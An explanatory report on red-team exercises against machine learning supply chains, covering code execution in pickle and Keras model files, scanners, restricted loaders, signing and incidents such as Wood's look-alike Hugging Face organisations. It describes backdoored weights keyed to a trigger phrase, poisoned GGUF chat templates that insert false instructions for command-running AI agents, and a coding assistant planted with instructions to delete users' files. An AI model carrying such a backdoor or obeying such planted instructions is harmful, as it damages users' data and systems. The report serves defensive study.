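# Red-team exercises against machine learning supply chains, and machine learning as a tool for adversary emulation

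## What these exercises test, and the terms they use

A machine learning supply chain exercise imitates an attack that enters an organisation through the data, models or software it takes from others. The organisation authorises a red team to act as the attacker. The team puts a harmless file that looks like a compromised model into the organisation's systems and checks whether anybody notices. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team exercise more generally as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions" under real-world conditions, which assesses the organisation as well as its systems. Red teams also use machine learning to plan and carry out imitation attacks, since 2025 mostly in the form of language-model agents.

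Take an invented insurer. One of its data scientists wants to sort claims letters by subject, finds a text classifier on a public website for sharing models, downloads it and loads it. The classifier works about as well as its description promised. But during loading the same process also opened a connection to a server outside the company, and nothing about reading in a few hundred megabytes of numbers calls for that. (Some model formats let a file run code as it loads.)

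The red team built the file around a test payload, which is harmless, identifiable content that stands in for malicious code. The connection therefore carries only an agreed marker, whereas in a real attack it might carry away customer records. A control group of a few employees knows about the file and can stop the exercise. The defenders, who monitor the company's systems and respond to attacks, do not know about it. The exercise tests whether the import check rejects the file and, if it doesn't, whether any tool logs the connection, whether an analyst reads the alert, and whether that analyst knows whom to call in the data science team. It also tests whether anyone can list the other machines that have loaded the same file. A company can fail at the import check and still do reasonably well overall if it handles the later steps well. If it blocks the file by luck, its managers learn little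 about their analysts.

### Who trusts whom in the pipeline

The file travels along a machine learning pipeline, the series of systems that collect data, train or import a model, store it, test it and put it into use. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* divides the pipeline into eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. Each phase depends on the one before, and the team warns that a compromise in any phase probably affects others upstream or downstream. Outsiders supply data and models at several points. *Sentry* (2025), a design for authenticating models and datasets as they load, groups the participants into dataset providers, model providers, the hubs that distribute their work, and users.

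Data comes first, and whoever trains a model trusts the people who gathered and labelled the examples, who are often strangers. *ATLAS* (2026), the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists outside labelling services as a way in for attackers, because changing the labels changes what the model learns.

The insurer's data scientist trusted a stranger's model, and people do this on fairly thin evidence. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 95 developers who reuse models from Hugging Face, the main public hub. It asked how important ten kinds of information were when choosing a model. Of those who answered, 40.3% rated model size critical, 37.5% documentation and 34.7% the licence, but only 12.5% rated publication by a known organisation critical. These developers seemed to care more about whether a model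 suited their needs than about who made it. The list did not include signatures or scan results, so the survey cannot show where a security check would have ranked.

Published code provides similar evidence. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of them, spread across more than 5,000 repositories. The researchers also extracted the recurring ways in which Python code used the models, and none included a step to verify where a model came from. One sentiment classifier, flagged because its file could run code on loading, had over 655,000 downloads, 24 derived models and references in 449 repositories. A scanner's flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The code also comes from open-source projects, and it would not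 show a check that a company ran once, when the model arrived. Still, the insurer would be unwise to assume that someone upstream has already checked a model.

Inside the company, people rely on colleagues rather than strangers, and the trust is less explicit. The data scientist adapts the classifier to real claims letters. The people who evaluate it measure its accuracy and assume that the file is what the training team says it is, but a file that runs code while loading can still be accurate enough to pass. The model then goes into a model registry, which stores approved models for the company's other systems to fetch. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies of seven other countries endorsed, recommends a registry of specific versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. If deployment systems fetch models from the registry without a further check,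 anyone who can write to it can reach every system downstream. That access may be easier to get than managers suppose. NVIDIA's team noted that MLflow, a common tool for managing models and experiments, has no authentication by default.

The supply chain continues after deployment. *Atlas* (2025), a research framework for tracing a model's history that is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, describes a lifecycle in which data that clients send to a running model flows back into the training set. At the insurer, everyone who writes a claims letter would then supply a small part of the training data.

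### Supply chain compromise and the technique catalogues

MITRE keeps two public catalogues of attacker behaviour, ATT&CK for computer systems generally and ATLAS for AI systems. Both give each entry an identifier and group techniques, which are things an attacker does, under tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting in or stealing data. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK for enterprise systems reached 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in October. ATLAS has 16 tactics, and Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that it has moved to monthly releases.

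ATT&CK lists supply chain compromise as entry T1195. Its definition, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, covers attackers who "manipulate products or product delivery mechanisms prior to receipt by a final consumer" to compromise data or systems. They can tamper with development tools, source code, update mechanisms or intercepted shipments. Some distribute the tampered product widely but continue the attack against only a few chosen victims.

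ATLAS has a narrower entry, AML.T0010, for the parts of the supply chain specific to AI. Its branches are hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software, which sometimes includes a model) and the tools that AI agents call. Each branch has a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. As of July 2026, hardware is labelled only Feasible, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a research or academic setting. Container registries are labelled Demonstrated. The other four branches are labelled Realized, which means that attackers have used the technique in real attacks.

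Adrian Wood argued in the 2023 conference slides *You sound … confused anyways* that an attacker who gets into a machine learning engineer's environment this way is already close to sensitive data, because these engineers have to work with restricted data, usually of the highest classification. Passwords and access keys tend to be nearby too. Heavy reading of sensitive data would stand out on an accountant's laptop, but it looks normal in this environment. Wood quoted a security product's assessment that some suspicious activity "may be expected due to machine learning training". The slides report one practitioner's experience and contain no measurements. The Australian guidance supports the underlying point, though, since organisations often keep training data in a single place for efficient retrieval, and pooled data attracts thieves. This is a harder test for defenders than most, because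 they have to distinguish theft from legitimate bulk reading.

### Four kinds of testing

"Red team" is a loose term, and a company that pays for a red-team exercise may get something else. Vendors now use the name for penetration tests, full simulations and compliance checks, according to *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), a statement of method from SpecterOps, a security firm that sells such tests. The colour comes from Prussian war games of the early 19th century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

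SpecterOps separates the services by what they measure. In a penetration test, the testers find and exploit weaknesses without trying to hide, because hiding slows the search. In a red team engagement, they try to avoid detection, the defenders get no warning, and the question is "Would you detect and respond to an attacker exploiting this?" A company with little monitoring should therefore start with a penetration test, as SpecterOps also advises. NIST's separate entry for *red team* also includes the aim of demonstrating what works for the defenders.

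Adversary emulation imitates a particular attacker or class of attackers. Testers study how that attacker operates and reproduce its techniques one by one, often using ATT&CK as the reference. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, favours this approach, arguing that penetration testing and red teaming do not necessarily represent the threats an organisation faces. A drawback is that defences tuned to one group's methods may miss another's. Testers who want to emulate attacks on AI systems also have little ready-made material. MITRE's project has begun to write scenarios, but the one that Cunningham and Dotter describe uses prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a chatbot reads, rather than a tampered model file.

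AI red teaming usually has yet another meaning. For language models, Majumdar and colleagues quote a definition of it as "a process where participants interact with the LLM under test" to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour, and no defender has to respond. Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025) note in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* that people also use the phrase for carrying out attacks with AI.

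| Kind of test | What the testers would do at the insurer | What the insurer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Look, without hiding, for ways to get an unapproved model loaded | Which weaknesses an attacker could exploit |
| Red team exercise | Plant the test file and leave the defenders uninformed | Whether the defenders notice, and how well they respond |
| Adversary emulation | Plant the file as one documented attacker did, then copy that attacker's next steps | How the defences hold up against that attacker |
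| AI red teaming of a model | Feed the classifier odd or hostile letters | Where the classifier's answers go wrong |

The rows can overlap. A red team that copies a recorded attack without telling the defenders is also doing emulation. There has been much less overlap between people who probe models and people who attack networks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the pre-engagement planning, scanning or conventional exploitation that are routine for cyber teams. These findings surely understate what red teams had done, because their work is largely confidential and Wood was already presenting attacks through model files in 2023.

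Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and adopt its rules of engagement and its practice of imitating realistic adversaries. Opponents reply that AI systems differ fundamentally from other software and need their own procedures, and that borrowed ones would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Whatever the merits of the merger for chatbots, there is a good case for it in exercises that use a planted model file. These exercises go badly if the data scientist who sees a model never speaks to the security analyst who sees a process making a strange connection.

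### Offensive and adversarial machine learning

Practitioners also distinguished between attacking machine learning and attacking with it. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022) quotes the security researcher Will Pearce's definitions of adversarial machine learning, the "Subdiscipline that specifically attacks ML algorithms", and offensive machine learning, the "Application of ML to offensive security problems". The post describes an adversarial exercise in which its author altered a deliberately disguised script until a classifier trained to spot such scripts labelled it normal. Offensive machine learning can be used against victims who use no machine learning themselves. The post's examples include better password guessing and more convincing spear phishing, which is fraudulent mail written for a particular recipient.

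The insurer's file fits neither definition. The attack is in the packaging, not the algorithm, so the classifier inside still sorts letters correctly, and the attacker needed no machine learning to make the file. Wood's *Offensive ML Playbook* (2023), a public collection of techniques for red teams, accommodates such cases by using three categories: offensive machine learning, adversarial machine learning and supply chain attacks. Wood generally included a technique only after testing it and preferred those with usable code, so the collection is more practical than a survey of research, but its coverage is less even. A category for defensive uses came later. Nearly all the adversarial and supply chain entries have ATLAS identifiers.

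The collection's title is confusing because "offensive ML" refers to both the whole collection and one of its divisions. Pearce's narrower sense of the term is more useful. The divisions also overlap slightly. For example, poisoned training data is an attack on the algorithm that arrives through a supplier, so it belongs under two of them.

### The model as route and the model as attacker

Wood, who works on the red team at the file-storage company Dropbox, told ITSPmagazine of an interest in both supply chain attacks and "the application of machine learning for red teaming and adversary emulation". The two subjects are related because a model can be the route into a target, like the insurer's classifier, or the attacker itself. In an authorised exercise, a model that acts as the attacker is called an AI operator, meaning a language-model agent that chooses and executes the steps.

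Criminals also use AI models in their attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis from the AI company Anthropic, sorted a year of real AI-assisted attacks by ATT&CK technique. ATT&CK suits these attacks because an intruder who uses a model still has to get in, move around and take things, and the catalogue already has entries for those acts. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

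A red team can combine the two roles. Once the insurer's test file has loaded, an AI operator could decide what an intruder would look at next, within whatever limits the company has set, while the defenders try to interpret what they see. The red team then has its own supply chain problem, because its operator runs on a model and calls tools that other people may have written. Compromised agent tools are already among the Realized branches of AML.T0010.

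## How loading a model can run code, and which checks catch it

The insurer's test file could open a connection while it loaded because some model formats hold instructions as well as numbers. In memory, a trained model is a set of connected objects, including arrays of weights, the layers that use them and settings. Serialization turns those objects into a string of bytes for storage or transfer, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Python, the language most people use for machine learning, has a built-in module called pickle that does both. Pickle can easily save almost any Python object, so PyTorch and many other machine learning libraries adopted it. Python's *pickle* manual warns that a malicious file can execute arbitrary code during loading and advises, "Only unpickle data you trust."

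### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a program that runs on a virtual machine, a very simple computer simulated in software. According to a comment in Python's source code, the machine has a stack, where it adds and removes objects at the top, and a memo, where it keeps objects for later use. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the loaded model.

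A few instructions are dangerous because they can reach outside the virtual machine that runs them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort these into three kinds. Import instructions fetch a function or class by name from the Python libraries on the user's computer. Invoke instructions call it with arguments from the file. Alter instructions change an existing object, which need not belong to the model.

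Harmless files need these instructions too. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps its weights in a separate file. When the model loads, pickle's virtual machine imports the library's function for reading weights, puts the file's name on the stack, calls the function and leaves the finished array on the stack. A malicious file follows the same steps with a different function, such as one that runs system commands. The file doesn't have to contain that function's code, because pickle stores functions by name and the victim's computer already has the code. The function runs before the model finishes loading, even if the user never asks the model a question.

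### Formats compared by design

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares model formats by whether they are code-based or data-based and whether they are self-contained. A code-based format such as pickle stores a model as instructions, while a data-based format describes it, often in JSON, a plain text notation for lists and named values. A self-contained file holds everything a program needs to rebuild the model. Other files hold only the weights, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else.

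| Format or feature | What it holds | Can it run code on loading? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions that rebuild Python objects | Yes, by design |
| Keras file | A JSON description of the layers, with weights | Yes, if a layer holds code and the user turns safe mode off; flaws in older versions allowed it with safe mode on |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, with weights | Its developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models |
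| Repository with its own Python | Weights and the source code that defines the model | Yes, once the user permits it |
| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operators | Unlikely |
| GGUF | Weights, chat template and other settings | No dangerous loading operation known in 2025 |
| Safetensors | Weights | No, barring a bug in the software that reads it |

Keras, a library for building neural networks, shows how a data-based format can still run code. Its Lambda layers let a developer wrap any Python expression as part of a model, and the saved file may then contain compiled Python. Safe mode, which is on by default, refuses to load such layers. Digregorio and colleagues still found three previously unknown flaws in Keras, and three in Skops, another format that relies on JSON, that let a file run code during loading. The maintainers fixed all six, so a company needs at least Keras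 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. Many users are slow to update, however, and Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most of the newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." That seems right for any format that can describe arbitrary Python objects.

Some repositories ship their own Python files because the standard libraries do not include the model's design. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, runs those files only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. Nguyen and colleagues found public projects that set it in the same line of code that loads a flagged model. The weights in such a repository may well be in safetensors format, so a company rule that allows only safetensors weights does not stop this code from running unless it also covers trust_remote_code.

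GGUF is a common format for running language models on ordinary computers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the tokenizer and the chat template as non-weight parts of the format. The tokenizer splits text into units for the model, and the chat template arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads. The template is applied when someone uses the model, after loading has finished, so changing it can change the model's input without changing the weights.

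### Altered weights are a different problem

None of these formats protects a company from malicious weights. An attacker can give a model a backdoor by training it to behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. The insurer's classifier might sort every letter correctly except those containing a certain phrase, which it would mark as already settled. It could do this even when loaded from a safetensors file, without starting a strange process or connecting to an outside server, so a security analyst would find nothing. The staff who evaluate the model might find the backdoor, but only if they happened to test the phrase.

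The database of flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues used has separate categories for code that runs on loading, backdoors, and threats that appear while the model is in use, such as unsafe operations inside its graph. Anyone who commissions an exercise should make the same distinction early, because a test file that runs code on loading would test import checks and security monitoring, whereas altered weights would mostly test the evaluators. The checks in the rest of this section deal mainly with code.

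### How common pickle is

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and only 9.3% of those used pickle.

The 45% and 9% figures, from about a year apart, describe different populations, so the difference between them can't be read as a decline. The 2025 count includes popular repositories of any age, many of them from years when pickle was the normal choice, while the 2026 count includes only new ones. A pickle repository from 2022 that was still popular in June 2026 would not appear in the later count. The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, while Qin and colleagues tested files that lacked a scan result and excluded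 580 that turned out not to need pickle.

Some of the gap probably reflects a real move to safer formats. However, Kellas and colleagues also tracked popular repositories for roughly two years, and monthly downloads of those with pickle files were still rising at the end. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, and people who adapt a model released in safetensors sometimes add a pickle file of training settings. A company could better measure its own exposure by counting the files its staff load.

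### Restricted loaders

The most direct defence is to limit what a pickle file may import. Python lets programmers replace the step that looks up functions and classes by name, and a restricted loader can therefore refuse any name not on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader, called weights-only loading, has been the default since version 2.6. It accepts arrays of numbers, basic Python types and a small set of PyTorch functions.

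Weights-only loading works well until a harmless model needs something that it blocks. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. People then turn the protection off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, did so in the library itself so that its models would load. Digregorio and colleagues also note that someone loading a weights-only file still has to get the model code from somewhere. If the user copies that code from an untrusted repository, the original risk returns.

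Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to fit the approved list to each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the class that defines the model, to work out which other classes such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to restore them. It then produces a policy with two lists, one of names that a file may import and one of functions that it may call. Across the 16 libraries in the evaluation, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 names, while the call lists had 61 to 64.

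PickleBall then replaces the standard pickle module and enforces the policy during loading. If a file imports something the policy does not allow, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the placeholder is later used. Benign models often contain leftover training records that are not needed for predictions, and the placeholders let these models load anyway. Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

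The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same answer as it did without PickleBall. They also ran three existing tools on the same files: PyTorch's loader, a scanner called ModelScan, and ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a file and records what it does.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models stopped or flagged, of 252 |
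|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 84 | 95 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's weights-only loader. The gain came entirely from four libraries whose models the weights-only loader always rejected. On the other twelve, PickleBall did no better, and in one case did slightly worse. It loaded only 15 of 51 models from the newest of the YOLO image-recognition libraries. A company that uses mostly plain PyTorch models would gain little from PickleBall, but one that works with speech recordings or text tagging might gain a lot.

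The perfect score on malicious models should be discounted somewhat, because existing scanners had found 82 of the 84 files, so attacks that scanners tend to miss are probably under-represented. Qin and colleagues later inspected the collection and concluded that one of the "malicious" files was harmless. PickleBall also cannot rule out an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. Five of the 16 libraries needed small manual changes to their source code before the analysis would work. Even so, allowing only listed functions is a sounder principle than trying to list everything dangerous, and both restricted loaders stopped every attack in the set.

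### Scanners

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it and reports what looks suspicious. Most pickle scanners check the function names in a file against a list. ModelScan lists dangerous functions, Fickling lists safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, does both. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that widely used scanners failed to flag, so a clean result is fairly weak evidence that a file is safe.

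Function names don't reliably show whether a file is malicious, because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Many YOLO models, for instance, use a general Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Scanners flag it because an attacker could use it too. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, were labelled "caution".

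DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, is meant to assess how a file uses a function. It starts the loading process with the machine learning framework's own software, so it examines the same pickle instructions that a real load would run. It then imitates the pickle machine, running routine instructions as usual but recording a symbol in place of any import, call or alteration that could be risky. The record shows which function the file would have called, with what arguments, and what would have happened to the result.

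A full record can be very long, so DITTO keeps only the risky steps and whatever led to them. This cuts the average length by 88.9%, and in one malicious example it reduced 258 steps to two. A language model then uses the remaining steps to classify the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else, and writes an explanation for the analyst.

The test set had 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner processed, which makes ModelScan look better than it should because it failed to process about a fifth of the test set.

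| Scanner | Files processed, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |

These are strong results, though the same people designed the scanner and assembled the test, and they made nine of the malicious files themselves. Missing none of 92 malicious files is also compatible with a true miss rate of around 3%, even if future attacks resemble these. The results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Three runs with the default model produced 20 false alarms in total, and in seven of these the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning.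 An attacker might also put text in a file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that is too little evidence to show that DITTO reliably resists them.

People who rely on a public hub usually see only a label. Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict among its scanners, so "Safe" means that none of them flagged the file. Digregorio and colleagues found files labelled "Safe" that no scanner had been able to examine properly. They also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said that using a hub such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable about loading a shared model. The name of a setting had a similar effect. When safe mode was on, average comfort with a piece of Keras code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about code execution fell from 44 to eight.

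### False alarms over a year

Suppose the insurer's staff import 5,000 harmless pickle files and one malicious one in a year, and the scanner flags the malicious one. In an earlier comparison by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. At that rate, the insurer would get 1,255 false alarms, compared with 35 at DITTO's rate of 0.7%.

If *f* is the false-positive rate and *N* the number of harmless files, the chance that an alert is the real attack is 1/(1 + *fN*). That is one in 1,256 at the higher rate and one in 36 at the lower. At 15 minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 314 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to check all the alerts at the higher rate, and nine hours at the lower. Few analysts would still read carefully after the first few hundred alerts. DITTO's extra four seconds per file add up to under six hours of computer time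 over the year.

Published scores don't reflect this because malicious files are much more common in test sets than in real use. About one file in eleven in DITTO's test was malicious, so roughly 93% of its alerts were correct. At the insurer, fewer than 3% of the same scanner's alerts would be correct, even with the same error rate.

The figures are only illustrative because the 706 files were not a random sample. They comprised 685 files without a valid Hugging Face scan result and 21 that the hub had wrongly labelled "unsafe". PickleScan did slightly worse on the full test set, where its rate of 28.7% would mean 1,435 false alarms. But false alarms tend to repeat. If 300 of them come from the same harmless function in the same YOLO library, an analyst can investigate it once and write an exception, though the exception has to be narrow or it will let an attack through. In an exercise,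 an analyst may miss the test file because it arrived among many false alarms, so the control group should find out how many there were before it blames the analyst.

### Signatures and provenance records

A signature establishes who vouches for a file and whether it has changed since it was signed, while scanners and restricted loaders check what the file does. As *Sentry* explains, the signing software computes a hash, a short digest that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), publishers using Sigstore, a widely used signing system, log in with an existing identity and receive a short-lived certificate, so they don't have to protect a long-lived secret key, and the signature goes into a public log.

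An attacker can sign a malicious model, so a signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. If the stranger who published the insurer's classifier had signed it, the data scientist would know only that it came from that stranger. Signing is more useful inside the company, where staff can sign each model when they approve it and deployment systems can verify the signature before every load. If someone then swaps a file in the model registry, the systems will detect the mismatch.

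Signing protects a model only if the signature covers everything that affects the model's behaviour and is verified. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people often sign only some of the files, such as the weights, and leave templates and configuration files open to change. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs blocks the attack in that paper. The Model Signing specification from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, covers the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that the check at the point of use is still manual.

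Provenance records give more of a file's history. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how a record under SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, identifies the system that built the file and lists the instructions, settings and components used. A bill of materials lists only the contents. Neither a provenance record, a bill of materials nor a Sigstore signature establishes which registry delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a publisher who uploads one signed file to two registries produces identical signatures in both.

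Many people run language models as quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually makes these copies, and the developer's signature on the original weights can't verify them. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could use the published information to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Under their rules, none of the repositories recorded enough information to do this, partly because GGUF has no field for the details of the software build.

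The obstacle is mostly missing information. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tried, but when they supplied two missing settings, they matched seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could record those settings if users asked for them. Even an exact match would only show that nobody tampered with the file during conversion, because a backdoor in the original weights would carry over.

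### Isolation and runtime monitoring

Isolation limits what the code can reach when it runs. The insurer could load each new model in a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, with no internet access, customer records or stored passwords. Qin and colleagues used an isolated container to test files whose format they could not otherwise confirm. A file that loads there without suspicious activity may still be malicious, but it has much less to steal.

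However, the data scientist eventually needs real claims letters to adapt the classifier. One workaround is to load the model once in isolation, save only the weights as safetensors and pass those on. This gets rid of the pickle instructions, provided somebody also deletes the original file. Any alterations to the weights remain, and Kellas and colleagues note that converting between formats still causes compatibility problems.

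Defenders can also monitor a model as it loads. Python produces an audit event naming each function or class that pickle looks up, and operating-system tools can record new processes, connections and file access. PickleBall's evaluation gives some idea of normal loading. Across all the models from each library, twelve of the 16 libraries used only three to five different functions or classes, while the newest YOLO library used 63. An unfamiliar name should therefore stand out in many pipelines, though a company with many YOLO models would need a longer list of expected names.

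ModelTracer, which takes this approach, raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones, because it treated only a few kinds of system activity as suspicious. It also has to run a file to check it, so Qin and colleagues considered it unsafe to use on an ordinary machine and left it out of their comparison.

Once the insurer's import check has failed, the defenders depend on monitoring to detect the attack. A log entry that records only that Python connected to an outside server will not help them much, since a data scientist's computer does that all day. The entry must also show that Python was loading a model at the time, and which file it was.

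## Choosing which attack to imitate

A red team could test the insurer's monitoring with any file that makes an odd connection while it loads. The result is more useful if the file behaves like one a real attacker used, because managers can then ask whether the company would have caught that attacker. Most of the preparation is reading. The red team picks a well-documented incident, lists what the attacker did, and matches each behaviour to an entry in the technique catalogues. It then drops any behaviour that could not happen at this company and writes down what a defender should observe for each of the rest.

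### Reading an incident for its steps

MITRE has already done some of the matching. *ATLAS* contains case studies that divide an incident into steps, each with a technique, a tactic, a short description and a pointer to the next step. One covers Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension. The attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add malicious code to the project's repository. The code went out automatically in the next release, and users who upgraded got an assistant with instructions to delete their files and cloud resources. A company that used the extension could have observed only the upgrade and what followed, so the earlier steps are background in a scenario for that company.

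Some steps in these case studies are hypothetical. PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces AML.CS0027, the record of Wood's 2023 exercise. The record states only that the researcher "could have searched" for models inside the victim's systems, and the harm in the last step is also conditional. A red team can still include such steps, but it shouldn't tell managers that an attacker took them.

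A red team can first sort attacks by their maturity labels in ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. But even a Realized label is weak evidence that an attack matters to a particular company. If the insurer runs no GGUF models, it can skip an attack that depends on them, however often criminals use it elsewhere.

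### Wood's exercise against real companies

Much of this practice goes back to Adrian Wood, who spoke at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023 about attacking real companies through Hugging Face. Wood also wrote on the blog 5stars217 about trying several methods almost at once against many targets. At least some of the work earned bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report weaknesses.

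Wood registered Hugging Face organisations under the names of well-known companies that had no official page there, at first only to make the uploaded models look credible. Then engineers from those companies started asking to join. As the administrator, Wood could read and change any model they uploaded, including private ones. This removed the hardest part of the attack, which was persuading victims to try an unfamiliar model. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, but Wood did not notice the mark affecting anyone's behaviour.

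The malicious models were Keras files that trained normally and gave plausible output while starting a remote-access program in the background. A server checked the network address of each machine that ran a model and sent the program only to those in the target's range, both to protect bystanders and to avoid attention. Once inside, Wood usually found passwords and access keys in shared notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts).

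One company's tools did catch an early version. The investigator who reviewed the alert thought the behaviour was probably normal for model training and suggested the team confirm this with the user. The company took it no further. According to Wood, a public malware-scanning service would have recognised the program if anyone had submitted it. For anyone planning an exercise, the most useful detail in the account is that the detection tool worked and the failure came when a person had to interpret its alert.

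Wood doesn't say how many companies were approached, how many engineers joined or how many files ran, so the account shows that the method can work but not how often. In a follow-up, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024), Wood called look-alike organisations the "single most effective way" to get malicious models in front of people. Without something like this, a malicious model is one file in an enormous collection, and probably nobody will ever run it.

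### Malicious models since 2025

Attackers have since repeatedly put malicious models on Hugging Face. In early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found models there that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded them. PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face* notes that the site's pickle scanner had not flagged them.

A more elaborate case followed in May 2026, when someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy differed mainly in telling users to run a script, which fetched a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository became the hub's top trending entry, with about 244,000 downloads and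 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. The false popularity was part of the attack, which makes the case especially relevant to companies whose staff choose models by download count.

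*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the broadest search so far, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. It found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two attackers were responsible. One hid a Windows remote-access program inside two model files, but the program did nothing when the models were loaded. Days later, the same attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. The other attacker's templates waited for a trigger phrase and then inserted a false instruction for any AI agent that could run commands on the user's machine.

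The insurer can't use five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, as its chance of downloading a malicious model. People don't choose models at random, and five is only what one method found among the repositories online that day. A look-alike organisation of the kind Wood created might contain no malicious file until an employee uploaded a model to it, so a search for malicious files would miss it. The "2400+ victims" in the title is also an overstatement, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a file several times without using it.

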